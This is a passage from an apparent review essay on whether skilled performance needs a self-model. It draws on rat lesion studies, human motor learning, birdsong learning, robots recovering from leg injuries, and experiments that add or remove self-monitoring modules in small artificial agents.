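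These experiments are the best evidence that an animal can need something to learn a skill that it no longer needs to perform it. The result does not hold for every skill. In *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement*, researchers used light to switch off animals' cortex briefly during a learned reach for a pellet, and found that the animals needed it both to start the reach and to carry it out. They suggest that the results differ because a reach has to end at an exact place, whereas Kawai's rats only had to time an interval. The one rat that did badly after its lesions had made unusually precise movements to the lever. Switching off the cortex briefly is also a more sudden disturbance than a lesion, which leaves an animal time to recover.

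In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution depends on demands*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) kept the movements similar and varied the need for flexibility. Their rats had to press three levers in a prescribed order. Six rats practised a single order until it was automatic. Seven others also practised a single order, but in separate sessions they followed lights showing which lever to press next, then repeated that order from memory. The researchers then destroyed the motor cortex in both groups.

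| Training | Sequence tested after the lesions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed order only | The fixed order | Five of six rats recovered within days |
| Fixed order and changing orders | Changing orders, from lights or memory | Near the chance level of 1 in 12, and still impaired after a month |
| Fixed order and changing orders | The fixed order | Near chance, with no recovery after further training |

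The last row is the most surprising because, before the lesions, both groups had performed the fixed order with similar speed and success after a similar number of practice trials. Only one group could still do it without the motor cortex. Two performers who look equally automatic may therefore rely on different mechanisms, depending on what else they have learned. A tennis player uses the same movements in many combinations, so she resembles the rats with mixed training more than those that learned a single order.

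Mizes and colleagues explain the result with a simple neural network that has a cortical and a subcortical part. The subcortical part receives information about the movement in progress but not about the lights. If pressing the left lever always precedes pressing the right one, the subcortical part can learn to produce the second movement whenever it detects the first. If the centre lever sometimes comes next instead, the subcortical part needs information about the lights, which only the cortical part can supply. When the researchers silenced the cortical part, the network failed and succeeded on the same tasks as the rats. But they had built the difference in access to the lights into the network, so this match shows that their explanation is consistent, and other experiments are needed to confirm it.

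### What the lesions leave open

The lesion experiments cannot show that a trained rat acts without information about itself. None of these researchers set out to remove a self-model, and there is no reason to think that the motor cortex contains one. A rat without a motor cortex can still feel its limbs, and it still has its cerebellum, where many neuroscientists locate forward models.

The explanation by Mizes and colleagues implies that the rat tracks its own actions during performance and uses this information to help control them. In their network, even the fixed sequence runs because each movement triggers the next, through either a copy of the motor command or a sensation from the limb. This tracking meets the lenient criterion for a self-model, although the rat may be registering only which movement has just taken place.

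Applying the results to people also requires caution. Mizes and colleagues chose rats partly because rats depend less on the motor cortex for basic movements than humans and other primates do. The general idea that training can shift control from one mechanism to another may apply to people better than the anatomical findings do.

The shift doesn't have to be permanent either. *Dynamic engagement of the motor cortex in controlling movement* (Dragoi, Loschinskey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the motor cortex of mice can switch in and out of control during what looks like one continuous movement. It stays engaged while the animal is uncertain how its actions will turn out, and disengages quickly once the outcome is predictable. If human brains work similarly, a tennis player could use stored routines for the first part of a stroke and fresh computation for the rest.

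### Whether training needs self-evaluation

On the stronger form of the offline-training reply, training itself requires a self-model. The obvious example is what psychologists of expertise call deliberate practice, in which a learner chooses a weakness, works on it, and compares the result with a standard, as when a player spends an hour on her second serve. According to an essay on the philosophy site Minds Online, people often go on practising a skill long after they can perform it reasonably well. Du and colleagues interpret deliberate practice as a way of breaking habits, which would explain why repetition alone is not enough, since a player who repeats a flawed serve makes the flaw more automatic.

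In 2003, the psychologist Matt Rossano argued that expertise is evidence of consciousness, because experts acquire their skill through deliberate practice and deliberate practice requires conscious self-evaluation. If he is right, the absorbed expert whom Dreyfus describes must once have watched herself closely. But his argument assumes that nobody could reach the same skill in another way, and observing how human experts practise cannot establish that.

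Laboratory research supports the view that people often learn movements by thinking about them. *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* (Tsay, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviews tasks that scientists had long thought people learned unconsciously. When a computer rotates a cursor's path by 45 degrees, people soon learn to hit the target. If the experimenter then asks them to aim straight at it, only about 15 to 25 degrees of their correction remains. The rest was a deliberate change of aim, which people can report when asked before each movement. When a mirror reverses the cursor's path, the changes of aim that people report account for over 90 per cent of the learning.

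A strategy such as "aim left of the target" is information about the learner's own future action, so it counts as a self-model on the lenient definition. Tsay and colleagues add that people may become unable to describe or deliberately control a strategy once they have stored it completely in long-term memory. An expert who cannot explain her stroke may therefore still have worked it out consciously as a beginner. However, these experiments concern simple reaching tasks and do not show how much of a tennis stroke players ever worked out consciously.

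Kawai's rats needed less self-evaluation because the apparatus determined which intervals earned a reward. The standard of success lay outside the animal, as it does in Dreyfus's example of a trainer adjusting a neural network. The rat's brain still needed some trace of what the rat had just done for the reward to strengthen the right movements. In the network by Mizes and colleagues, the subcortical part learns only when a reward coincides with a copy of the motor command.

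### How a zebra finch could assess its own song

A young male zebra finch learns without a reward from outside. He first memorises the song of an adult tutor and then practises until his own song matches it. Something in his brain must tell good attempts from bad ones. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) presents a computer model in which a single circuit both memorises the tutor's song and assesses the bird's own. It would work as follows:

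1. While the young bird listens to the tutor, areas that will later control his singing send signals to a circuit that also receives the sound.
2. The circuit learns to use those signals to cancel the sound of the tutor's song, so that its neurons respond less and less to it.
3. When the bird sings, the circuit tries to cancel what he hears in the same way. An accurate copy of the tutor's song cancels well, and a poor copy leaves activity over.
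4. The leftover activity serves as an error signal, and the bird keeps the changes to his song that reduce it.

*Correctness is its own reward* reports that the leftover activity in its model resembled recordings from real birds. The study then used this activity to train a simple artificial agent by trial and error, and the agent learned to reproduce the sounds of adult song. One of the paper's public reviewers comments that this part is best understood as showing that the error signal is sufficient for learning, because the agent is much simpler than the bird's own learning system. The reviewer also notes that the agent receives only a single number, the neurons' average activity.

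That number measures how far the song is from the target, but doesn't show which muscle or movement caused the fault. The agent still improves by trying variations and keeping those that lower the number. This challenges the stronger form of the offline-training reply, because in the model, evaluating the result is enough for the agent to improve.

The circuit also does not need to represent whose song it is processing, because it applies the same comparison to the tutor's song and the pupil's. It therefore does not meet the strict criterion for a self-model, but it meets the lenient one, because it holds information about the quality of the bird's performance and uses it to improve that performance. If real finches learn in this way, self-directed training requires a signal about one's own success but not a representation of oneself as oneself. A richer self-model could still speed up training,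 as in epicurus's coaching story.

### Learning during rest

The division between training and performance leaves out a third period, after practice, when the learner is doing neither but memories of the skill continue to change. Disturbing the human motor cortex soon after a practice session can weaken a new skill, but the same disturbance later has little effect. During this consolidation the learner has no current performance to monitor, so explicit self-monitoring can have no direct role in it.

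Some researchers have argued that consolidation also takes place within seconds. People who practise a short sequence of key presses in brief bouts often begin a new bout faster than they ended the last one, an improvement called a "micro-offline gain". Critics have recently challenged the idea that these gains reflect learning. People slow down during each bout as they tire, so a pause could restore their speed without adding to their skill. Experimenters can separate the two explanations by comparing people who practise with and without pauses, and testing both groups after a proper rest. If the benefit of the pauses disappears in that test, the gains were mainly recovery. The dispute does not affect whether consolidation occurs over hours.

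### Fixed sequences and flexible policies

If training stored a fixed series of movements, as the word "routine" suggests, experts' actions should become less varied with practice. Catenacci Volpi, Greaves and colleagues (2021), in *Skilled motor control implies a low entropy of states*, tested this prediction against the alternative that skilled people vary their actions to keep results constant. For example, a driver holds a steady speed by pressing the pedals differently uphill and downhill.

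In the experiment, 36 people used two keys to swing a simulated pendulum upright and balance it there. After four practice trials of up to three minutes each, they tried eight pendulums of different lengths for two minutes each. Shorter pendulums swing faster and are harder to control. The researchers measured variety by entropy, defined for the states of the pendulum as

*H*(*S*) = −Σ *P*(*s*) log *P*(*s*),

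where *P*(*s*) is the proportion of time spent in state *s*, a combination of angle and speed. The entropy is zero if the pendulum never leaves one state, and high if it spends equal time in many. They also calculated the entropy of actions given the state, which is high if people press different keys when the pendulum is in the same state.

Success went with less varied states and more varied actions. The rank correlations were −0.98 and 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed rankings. These figures are weaker evidence against fixed sequences than their size suggests. The researchers pooled all the pendulum lengths, so much of the correlation may reflect the difference between easy and hard pendulums. They also scored success by how long the pendulum stayed nearly upright and nearly still, and a pendulum that stays there necessarily visits few states.

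The remaining problem is with the measure of actions. Each trial produced 7,161 samples, which the researchers sorted into 72,000 possible states. If a pendulum passes through a state only once, the calculation includes only one key press for that state, so the action there counts as perfectly predictable. A pendulum that swings wildly passes through many such states, so unsuccessful trials would tend to show low action entropy whatever people did.

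The conclusion is still plausible. Small errors in balancing an upright pendulum grow, so no fixed series of key presses could keep it balanced for long. But the participants had only a few minutes' practice, so the experiment provides little evidence about what changes as people become experts.

Huberdeau, Haith and Krakauer (2023), in *Continuous motor skills as flexible control policies*, followed people for longer. Participants tilted a tablet computer to steer a car along a narrow, winding track without falling off. Four groups practised for one, three, five or ten days, then tried a mirror image of the track, which required a different sequence of turns. If participants had stored the original sequence as one unit, those who had practised longer should have done worse on the new track.

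From the third day onwards, people fell off sooner on the mirrored track than on the familiar one. But the difference was about the same after three, five and ten days, and performance on the mirrored track improved as people practised on the original. Their successful runs were equally consistent on both tracks. The researchers worked out the policy people used, meaning how they tilted the tablet in each situation, and found that it transferred fully to the mirrored track. People fell off sooner there because they had more lapses, or moments when they departed from that policy.

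A policy that transferred completely should have worked equally well on both tracks, so the lapses need an explanation. People may have learned when the familiar track needed the most care but not known this for the new one. They may also have stored some of the original sequence, as Huberdeau and colleagues acknowledge when discussing the lower success rate. The main result still supports the view that training stores a way of responding to situations rather than a list of movements.

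This makes the offline-training reply more credible, because a policy can handle situations that never occurred in practice. It also limits the reply, because a policy needs the current state to choose an action. When a player is controlling their own arm, that state includes the arm's position and speed. Training can store how to respond to each position, but it cannot store where the arm will be at a given moment in a future match. At least this information about the body has to arrive during performance, even if it passes straight from the senses into the next command.

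### Automatic and intermittent self-models

Two theories remove the need to choose between a self-model used throughout performance and one used only during training. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* uses Anderson's account of rules to explain how self-regulation becomes automatic. With practice, a learner compiles an instruction such as "notice when your attention wanders and bring it back" into an if–then rule. The thesis distinguishes such skills from rigid habits by the learner's ability to adjust monitoring and control as circumstances and internal states change.

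Once a player has cached a stroke, she no longer needs the calculation that produced it, but a compiled rule about her own state of mind still requires monitoring. For example, the rule "if I am thinking about the score, then look at my racket strings" works only if some process registers what she is thinking about. Practice removes only the effort of this monitoring and her ability to report it. Researchers could test the theory with a distracting second task, which should disturb self-regulation less in trained people than in beginners.

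In *On-off synecdoche*, Martinez-Saito proposes that the brain models the self only intermittently. He describes the model as a simplified representation that stands for the whole physical self, as a part can stand for a whole, and is "invoked only when needed to expedite inference". On this view, a player might return twenty balls without a self-model and form one when she mishits the next. That would reconcile her reports of being absorbed with her ability to correct herself. However, the proposal is part of a theory of consciousness, and it rests partly on the claim that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls. Conant and Ashby's theorem does not establish that claim in the sense he needs.

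The motor cortex of the mice disengages when outcomes become predictable. This parallels Martinez-Saito's proposal but isn't direct evidence for it, since an active motor cortex is not the same as an active self-model. The proposal also has a practical problem. If the brain calls up a self-model only when needed, some process has to detect the need. Dreyfus's alarm, which compares current with past performance, could do this for the tennis player, but it would have to check every stroke, including those that went well.

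## Changing the body or the task to see how far trained behaviour stretches

A strained shoulder would test how far a tennis player's practised strokes can adapt, but researchers cannot inspect her nervous system to see how she copes. Robots are easier to study because engineers can remove a leg and also choose what the controller stores, what information it receives and what it estimates while the robot moves.

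Suppose one of a legged robot's legs stops working, so its usual gait no longer suits its body. Engineers have developed three designs that might get it walking again. A self-modelling robot infers a new model of its body and uses it to plan. A repertoire robot searches a large collection of gaits computed before the damage. An adaptive policy, trained on many simulated bodies or conditions, adjusts to the change using the robot's last few moments of movement.

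### Inferring a new body

In 2006, engineers at Cornell University built a four-legged robot with eight motors and two tilt sensors, and did not tell it how its parts fitted together. It worked this out in five steps:

1. The robot made an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. A program generated 15 candidate self-models, each a simulated body that might explain the recordings.
3. The program searched for a movement about which the candidates disagreed as much as possible.
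4. The robot made that movement, and the program used the result to improve the candidates.
5. After 16 movements, the program took the most accurate model, used it to find a way of walking in simulation, and had the robot walk that way.

The third step chooses movements that help tell the candidates apart. If some candidates have a short right leg and others a long one, leaning on the left leg would tilt them all the same way, but leaning on the right leg would show which were wrong. Robots that chose their movements this way identified their own structure more often than robots that made the same number of random movements.

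The engineers then removed the lower part of one leg. Starting from its old model, the robot could detect that the leg was shorter and produce a new gait. It needed only 16 physical movements, but about 250,000 simulated ones. After the damage, the program could change the size of the body's parts but not their arrangement, so it could represent a shorter leg but not a seized motor. The simulations probably also modelled friction inaccurately, which would explain why the robot didn't walk as planned.

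Later robots have learned such models from camera images. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (Hu, Chen and Lipson, 2022; journal version 2025) describes a legged robot with 12 joints and a forward-facing camera. A neural network receives five successive images and a proposed motor command, and predicts how the robot's position and orientation will change. About five times a second, the robot runs 100 proposed commands through the network and carries out the one with the best predicted result.

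This robot detects damage by comparing its predicted movement with its actual movement. If a leg stops pushing, the robot travels less far than the network predicted. It then collects new images with its damaged body and retrains the network. Hu and colleagues used this method to restore a damaged robot's ability to walk. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) instead use a brief video of a robot's movements. They report that the resulting self-model also lets the robot plan, detect abnormalities and recover from damage.

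Hu and colleagues first trained the camera-based robot's network in a simulator that contained the measured weights of the robot's parts, although they say that the robot needs no prior knowledge of its body. Another program restricted the training movements to safe and useful gaits. The engineers therefore supplied much of the information about the intact body, but the robot had to learn about the injury from its own movements.

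### Searching a stored repertoire

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, avoided diagnosis altogether. Their robot has six legs and 18 motors. Before any injury, a program spent about two weeks evaluating 40 million gaits on a simulation of the intact robot. It sorted the gaits by how much of the time each leg touched the ground (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%) and kept the fastest gait of each type. Six legs give 5⁶, or 15,625, possible types, and the program found gaits for about 13,000 of them.

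When the robot's performance drops by more than a threshold set by the user, it begins a series of trials:

1. It selects the gait with the highest predicted speed, after adding a small bonus for uncertainty.
2. It walks that way for five seconds and measures its progress with a depth camera.
3. It corrects the predicted speed of that gait and, to a lesser extent, of similar gaits.
4. It stops when it has tried a gait at least 90 per cent as fast as the best one it still predicts.

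After a single trial, the correction is approximately

new prediction = old prediction − *k* × (predicted speed of the tested gait − its actual speed),

where *k* measures how similar a gait is to the one tested. It is 1 for the same gait and approaches 0 for very different ones.

Suppose the injured robot first tries a gait in which the dead leg should touch the ground half the time. The stored prediction is 0.30 metres per second, but the robot reaches only 0.06, a shortfall of 0.24. With Cully and colleagues' settings, a gait that differs only in using the dead leg a quarter of the time has a *k* of 0.75, so its prediction falls by 0.18, say from 0.29 to 0.11. A gait that keeps the leg off the ground has a *k* of 0.39, so its prediction falls by only 0.09, say from 0.25 to 0.16. The robot now favours the gait that keeps the leg off the ground, although it has not identified the leg as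 dead.

With one leg unpowered, the real robot recovered to a median speed of 0.22 metres per second. A standard hand-designed gait reached 0.03 with the same injury, and the method's gaits for the intact robot reached 0.32. Across four kinds of leg damage, recovery took a median of eight trials and 66 seconds. When Cully and colleagues removed the stored repertoire and directly searched the 36 settings that define a gait, they found no gaits that worked, so most of the useful searching had taken place before the injury.

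The method fails when the repertoire contains nothing suitable. Cully and colleagues also tested a robotic arm with 14 kinds of damage. It always reached its target with 12 of them, but with the other two it succeeded only 60 and 80 per cent of the time, because the repertoire lacked the positions that would have worked.

This robot comes close to what the offline-training reply describes. The detailed model of its intact body was used before the injury, on another computer. But the stored gaits were not enough, because the robot also had to learn which of them still worked. Its corrected speed predictions are information about what it can now do, which is the middle of the three grades of self-model. It can recover this information without updating any model of its body.

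### Adapting from recent movement

In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy for a four-legged robot entirely in simulation. During training, the policy had access to 17 values that a real robot could not observe directly: the mass and position of its load (three numbers), the strength of each of its 12 motors, the friction of the ground and the local height of the terrain. An encoder compressed these into eight numbers, called a latent vector because they have no individual labels. The policy and the encoder learned together by trial and error, so the vector came to contain whatever helped the robot walk.

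A second network then learned to estimate the eight numbers from the robot's last half-second of movements and commands. It can do this because the gap between a commanded movement and the actual one depends on the load, the motors and the ground. On the real robot, the second network updates its estimate ten times a second, and the policy uses the latest estimate to set the joints' target positions a hundred times a second.

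The policy can learn to compensate for a weak knee motor by setting the joint's target further ahead when the vector indicates the weakness. The motor produces a turning force proportional to the distance between the joint's target and its current position. With the settings Kumar and colleagues used, a force of 11 newton metres requires a target 0.2 radians ahead when the joint is still. If the motor delivers only 90 per cent of its normal force, the target must be 0.222 radians ahead to produce the same 11 newton metres.

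A motor that had failed completely would not respond to any target, so the robot would need a different gait. Kumar and colleagues varied motor strength only between 90 and 110 per cent during training and did not test the loss of a leg. RMA did work in some conditions outside its training. It was trained with loads of up to 6 kilograms, but the real robot carried up to 12 kilograms, equal to its own weight, with a high success rate. The robot also walked down outdoor stairs in 70 per cent of attempts, although it had not been trained on stairs. Some attempts failed because the robot fell suddenly on stairs or because rocks obstructed several of its legs.

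In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a policy on a much wider range of bodies. They generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and varied their masses, joints and motor settings. The policy received no description of the body it was controlling, but it had a memory of about 18 seconds that carried over from one attempt to the next. Training rewarded performance across several attempts, so the policy could benefit from using an early fall to learn how to walk in later attempts.

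Liu and colleagues locked a knee of a real four-legged robot while it was walking. It tipped forward, then shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking again after two to three seconds. Training had included no three-legged robots. When they cut off the robot's lower legs, it stepped in place before starting to move forward with large swings of its thighs. Liu and colleagues report this delay as seven to eight seconds in one place and tens of seconds in another. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third. These individual demonstrations show what the policy can do, but not how reliably.

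Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, also separated the estimate of the body from the walking policy. They trained one network to walk with a correct description of the robot's body, and another to estimate parts of that description, such as how far each joint can turn and how heavy the trunk is, from 0.4 seconds of movement. If a leg locks, the estimated range of its joints shrinks, and the walking policy responds. A real robot weighing 15.7 kilograms walked stably with a fully locked leg, and in another test with an extra 5 kilograms, where controllers that did not adapt failed. Training had varied joint range and trunk mass, so these were familiar kinds of change.

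Another approach is to give the policy an accurate description of its body instead of having it estimate one. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained a single policy for robots with two, three or four legs. The policy reads a file that lists each robot's parts and joints, and it also works on body shapes it has not trained on. But if a robot lost a leg, its file would still describe its old body. Something would have to detect the loss and correct the file before the policy could benefit from it.

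Engineers can also include injuries in training. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes several recent methods that train four-legged robots with faults such as loss of motor power. The paper itself examines whether a policy compensates better for weakened motors if its network reflects the structure of the robot's body. It cites earlier work in which such networks transferred better to other bodies and to disabilities. The structure of a controller's network can therefore contain information about the body, even if the controller never updates that information.

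### Comparing the recoveries

| Robot | Change | Stored beforehand | Estimated afterwards | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell robot, four legs | Lower part of a leg removed | Model of the intact body | Size of the body's parts | 16 movements, then a planned gait |
| Cully and colleagues, six legs | One or two legs damaged or missing | About 13,000 gaits and their simulated speeds | Speed of each gait | Median of 8 trials and 66 seconds |
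| Kumar and colleagues, four legs | Loads and difficult ground, no lost leg | Policy and estimator | Eight unlabelled numbers | Under a second |
| Liu and colleagues, four legs | Locked knee | Policy with 18 seconds of memory | No designated quantity | 2 to 3 seconds |
| Li and colleagues, four legs | Locked leg or added weight | Policy and estimator | Joint ranges and trunk mass | Correct estimate within 0.4 seconds |

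The times in the last column measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the designs. The 0.4 seconds is how long the estimates took to become accurate in simulation, after which the robot still had to regain its balance. The 66 seconds includes choosing gaits, walking and measuring progress until the robot found a gait good enough to keep. The figure for the Cornell robot does not include the 250,000 simulations.

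The injuries also differ in difficulty. A six-legged robot that loses a leg still has five, but a four-legged robot is left with three and must keep its weight within the triangle between its feet. A locked leg can still bear weight, unlike a missing one. The amount of computing done in preparation also differed. One repertoire took two weeks to compute, while training LocoFormer used about 500 times as much computing as training a policy for one robot.

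Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. In Kumar and colleagues' simulations with changing loads, motors and ground, RMA succeeded in 73.5 per cent of trials and a policy trained from the start without the vector succeeded in 62.4 per cent, which suggests that adapting added about 11 percentage points. Switching off RMA's adaptation after training lowered its success rate to 52.1 per cent, but that 21-point drop exaggerates the benefit because the policy had learned to rely on the vector.

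### Whether the latent vector is a self-model

Kumar and colleagues derive their eight numbers from 17 facts, 15 of which concern the robot's load and motors, although the name "extrinsics" suggests that the numbers describe only its surroundings. Because the policy uses the numbers to control the robot, they are a self-model by the lenient criterion, at least to the extent that they reflect those 15 facts.

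The vector mixes information about the robot with information about the world. When a robot walked onto an oily plastic sheet, two of the eight numbers changed and stayed changed after it had recovered its rhythm, so they evidently reflected the slippery surface. A heavy load and weak motors might produce the same vector if they called for the same adjustment. Kumar and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the vector only has to lead to the right action, not identify the cause. The vector is not a self-model by the strict criterion, because nothing in it represents the load or the weakness as the robot's own.

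The camera-based self-model also predicts what will happen if the robot makes a particular movement, so a planner can use it to compare movements. The vector of eight numbers only lets one policy adjust its behaviour. A planner given only those numbers could not work out whether the robot would fall if it lifted its left front leg.

Separate, labelled estimates of the body do not always help. Kumar and colleagues tried a version that estimated the original facts instead of the eight numbers, and it succeeded in only 56.5 per cent of trials. But Li and colleagues found that estimating the body first worked much better than turning recent movements directly into actions. These results need not conflict, because Li and colleagues estimated joint ranges and trunk mass, while Kumar and colleagues' version also had to estimate friction and terrain. Policies without a separate estimate usually need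 several seconds of history, which puts them at a disadvantage when they must adapt quickly.

LocoFormer has no designated vector for information about the body, but Liu and colleagues looked for such information inside its network. They ran the policy on four simulated humanoid robots and recorded the average activity of one of its layers. The activity was similar for all four during the first second, but by five seconds it had formed a separate cluster for each body. This fits the earlier inference that a policy trained on different bodies must keep track of which one it has in situations where those bodies need opposite actions. Liu and colleagues call the clusters "embodiment-specific internal models", but the clusters might only reflect differences in how the bodies move. To show that the policy uses them as information about its body, someone would have to change the activity and see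 whether the gait changed to suit another body.

A description of the body does not replace this adaptation. On ten unfamiliar robots, LocoFormer scored an average of 0.96 out of 1 for progress towards a goal. A policy that received a description of each robot's joints and dimensions, but had a much shorter memory, scored 0.78. On a two-legged robot without ankle joints, LocoFormer scored 0.87 and the other policy scored 0.07. The description left out properties such as motor strength, which a robot has to discover by moving. The two policies differed in both information and memory, so the experiment does not show how much each difference contributed.

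### Noticing that something is wrong

In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), Anderson and Perlis argued that AI systems are brittle because they cannot tell when they are failing. A brittle system fails completely when conditions differ even slightly from those it was designed for. One of their examples is a driverless vehicle in a desert race that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see. If it had expected to move forward and noticed that it wasn't moving, it could at least have tried something else.

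Their remedy is a metacognitive loop, a part of the system that monitors the rest. It detects an anomaly, meaning a departure from what the system expected, assesses the likely cause and directs a response, such as retraining a component, experimenting, asking for help or giving up. An injured robot with such a loop would detect that it was walking too slowly, identify a faulty leg as the likely cause, and then relearn its gait or call its operator.

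Anderson and Perlis tested the idea on a simulated agent in a world of 64 squares, two of which gave rewards. After the agent had taken 10,000 actions and learned a good policy, they changed the value of the rewards. The bigger the change, the worse an ordinary learning agent performed. An agent that discarded its policy and started again after its expectations were violated three times did better after large changes. An agent that could also ignore an anomaly or make a small adjustment did best overall, though it underperformed after medium-sized changes.

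Adaptive policies are a good test of this argument because they have no separate monitor. RMA keeps re-estimating its eight numbers, but it does not predict how well it should be walking and has no step for detecting that something has gone wrong. Yet it carried twice the heaviest load it had trained with, and LocoFormer walked on three legs. A system can therefore cope with changes well outside its training without an explicit metacognitive loop.

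Anderson and Perlis could reply that these policies do notice anomalies, since they respond to the gap between commands and results. Liu and colleagues similarly say that LocoFormer "detects" locked wheels and changes from rolling to walking. But if every response to an error counts as noticing, then a thermostat notices that a room is cold, and Anderson and Perlis's argument is no longer a reason to add a monitor.

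The argument is stronger for cases where adaptation fails. RMA can only set target positions for its joints, so it cannot stop the mission, ask for help or order new training. If its injured leg made walking impossible, it would keep issuing commands, like the vehicle at the fence. The repertoire robot does have a monitor, because a drop in speed starts its trials. Its success shows that a robot can benefit from detecting a problem without diagnosing it.

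### Three kinds of change

An adaptive policy has the clearest advantage within the training range. If the robot's leg only weakens, and training included weak legs, the policy already contains a suitable response and only has to estimate which of its responses to use. The self-modelling robot would need time to test and plan, and the repertoire robot would have to try several gaits. The offline-training reply works best in this case, although the policy still needs current information about the body.

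Outside the training range, each design works only if a different condition happens to hold. The adaptive policy works if the new body requires behaviour close to what it learned on other bodies, as three-legged walking apparently did. The repertoire robot needs a stored gait that avoids the injured part. The self-modelling robot needs a model flexible enough to represent the injury, and the Cornell robot's model could not have represented a seized motor. An explicit self-model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for recovery from an unforeseen injury.

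The designs differ in another way when the goal changes. Suppose the limping robot now has to walk backwards out of a ditch. If it has a self-model, it can keep that model and change only how it scores the predicted results. The camera-based robot used this method to walk forwards and backwards and to turn left and right. Hu and colleagues compare it to a tennis player who takes up badminton and has to learn new rules but not how to run or grip a racket. But the model predicts only how the robot will move as a whole, so it could not help the robot press a button with its foot.

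The repertoire of walking gaits records how far each gait takes the robot in a single direction, so it would need new predictions for walking backwards. Cully and colleagues' robotic arm had a more general repertoire, with one way of reaching each point in its workspace, so it could use the same repertoire for any target there. RMA was trained only to walk forwards. Li and colleagues' policy accepts commands to walk in different directions, so it can change direction without more training, but a task such as pressing a button would require more.

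The best case for a separate self-model is therefore a robot that must pursue an unfamiliar goal with an unfamiliar body. A fair test would run all three designs on the same robot with the same leg locked, leave both the damage and the new goal out of training, and count the preparation as well as the recovery. If only the self-modelling design succeeded, this would be evidence that a reusable model of the body is valuable in such cases, but not that it is necessary.

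## Removing, adding and detecting self-models in artificial agents

The robots that recovered from injury differed in far more than their self-models, so we cannot tell from their successes how much a self-model contributed. A more direct method is to change only the self-model, either by adding one to an agent that lacked it or by removing or disabling an existing one (called ablation), and observe what changes.

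### Adding three monitoring modules

*Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (Xie, 2026) tested whether small artificial agents survive better if they monitor themselves. The agents live on a circular track 100 units long, with five sources of food and two predators. At each step an agent moves left, moves right or stays put. It gains 1 point for eating and loses 5 for being caught. In a harder, changing version, the predators alternate between fast and slow phases, 30 per cent of the food is poisonous but looks like the rest, and noise corrupts what the agent perceives.

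The basic agent is a neural network with three levels, which process information at a fast, a medium and a slow pace. Xie added three modules:

- The metacognition module estimates the agent's confidence, measures how far its internal activity departs from what the module predicted, and divides attention among the three levels.
- The temporal self-model predicts the agent's own internal activity five steps ahead.
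- The subjective duration module estimates how much is happening and adjusts how heavily the agent discounts future rewards.

In the add-on design, the agent receives the modules' outputs as extra inputs, which it can use or ignore. In the integrated design, the outputs are part of the decision pathway. Low confidence strengthens the training signal that encourages exploration, surprise causes the levels to exchange information, and the predicted activity feeds directly into the part of the network that chooses actions.

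Xie trained each design 20 times from different random starting points (seeds). The score was the amount of food eaten per death over the whole training run, so it reflects both how quickly an agent learned and how well it finally performed. These are the results in the changing world after 50,000 steps.

| Agent | Adjustable parameters | Food per death (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
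| Add-on modules | 37,400 | 0.90 ± 0.20 |
| Modules on the decision pathway | 38,400 | 1.08 ± 0.35 |
| No modules | 26,700 | 1.03 ± 0.32 |
| Larger network, no modules | 38,600 | 1.18 ± 0.40 |
| Modules trained on random targets | Matched to the add-on design | 0.98 ± 0.30 |

The integrated agents scored 0.05 more than the agents with no modules. Scores varied so much between seeds that the standard error of this difference is about 0.11, more than twice the difference itself. Xie reports a p-value of 0.67, meaning that if the modules had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear in about two-thirds of such experiments. The integrated agents did better on 11 of the 20 seeds, about what chance would give. The data are compatible with a true effect from about −0.16 to 0.26, so the experiment did not show a benefit but cannot rule out a moderate one.

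The larger network without modules had the highest average, though its lead over the integrated agents was not significant either (p = 0.40). Its result is still a reason not to credit self-monitoring for the integrated agents' results. Integration doubled the number of inputs to the part of the network that chooses actions, and the extra capacity alone might have helped.

The integrated agents also scored higher than those with add-ons, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). When Xie integrated only the temporal self-model, the agents scored 1.04, compared with 0.96 for confidence alone and 0.94 for surprise alone. Most of the improvement over the add-on design therefore seems to come from predicting the agent's own activity, but this only brought the agents back to the level of those with no modules.

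### Why the agents ignored their add-ons

The add-on signals carried almost no information. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent's confidence typically varied by only about 0.002. In a run that Xie examined closely, the surprise signal did not change even when the agent died, and the subjective duration module varied the discount factor only between 0.99009 and 0.99027. When Xie artificially changed the confidence signal by 0.5, half its range, the agent's action probabilities hardly changed.

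The agents lost little by ignoring these signals, because the modules calculated them from internal activity that the rest of the network already had. Training the modules may even have slightly harmed performance by shifting the shared parts of the network away from choosing good actions and towards self-prediction. The add-on agents scored lower than agents with no modules, which fits this explanation, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14).

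The agents also had little to learn about themselves. Predators changed speed and food could be poisonous, but the agents' bodies stayed the same, and their observations included their position, velocity and energy. The theorems about capable agents imply that an agent must track a fact only if it affects which action is right. A self-model might be more useful to an agent whose speed or strength changed.

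Xie used tiny networks, with fewer than 40,000 parameters, and trained them only briefly. In a two-dimensional version of the world, agents barely learned, scoring 0.041 with add-on modules and 0.057 without modules, and Xie did not test the integrated design there. The findings are therefore weak evidence about larger networks or richer worlds.

### Removing a self-model from trained agents

Phua (2025) disabled a self-model after training in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* The agents move around a small grid, see a faint cue, and go to one of two places to indicate which cue it was. On half the trials, an agent must also give its confidence in that decision, from 0 to 1. Confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins a point if the decision was right and loses one if it was wrong. The self-model is a module that receives a summary of the agent's internal activity and its intended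 action. The agent's confidence depends entirely on this module.

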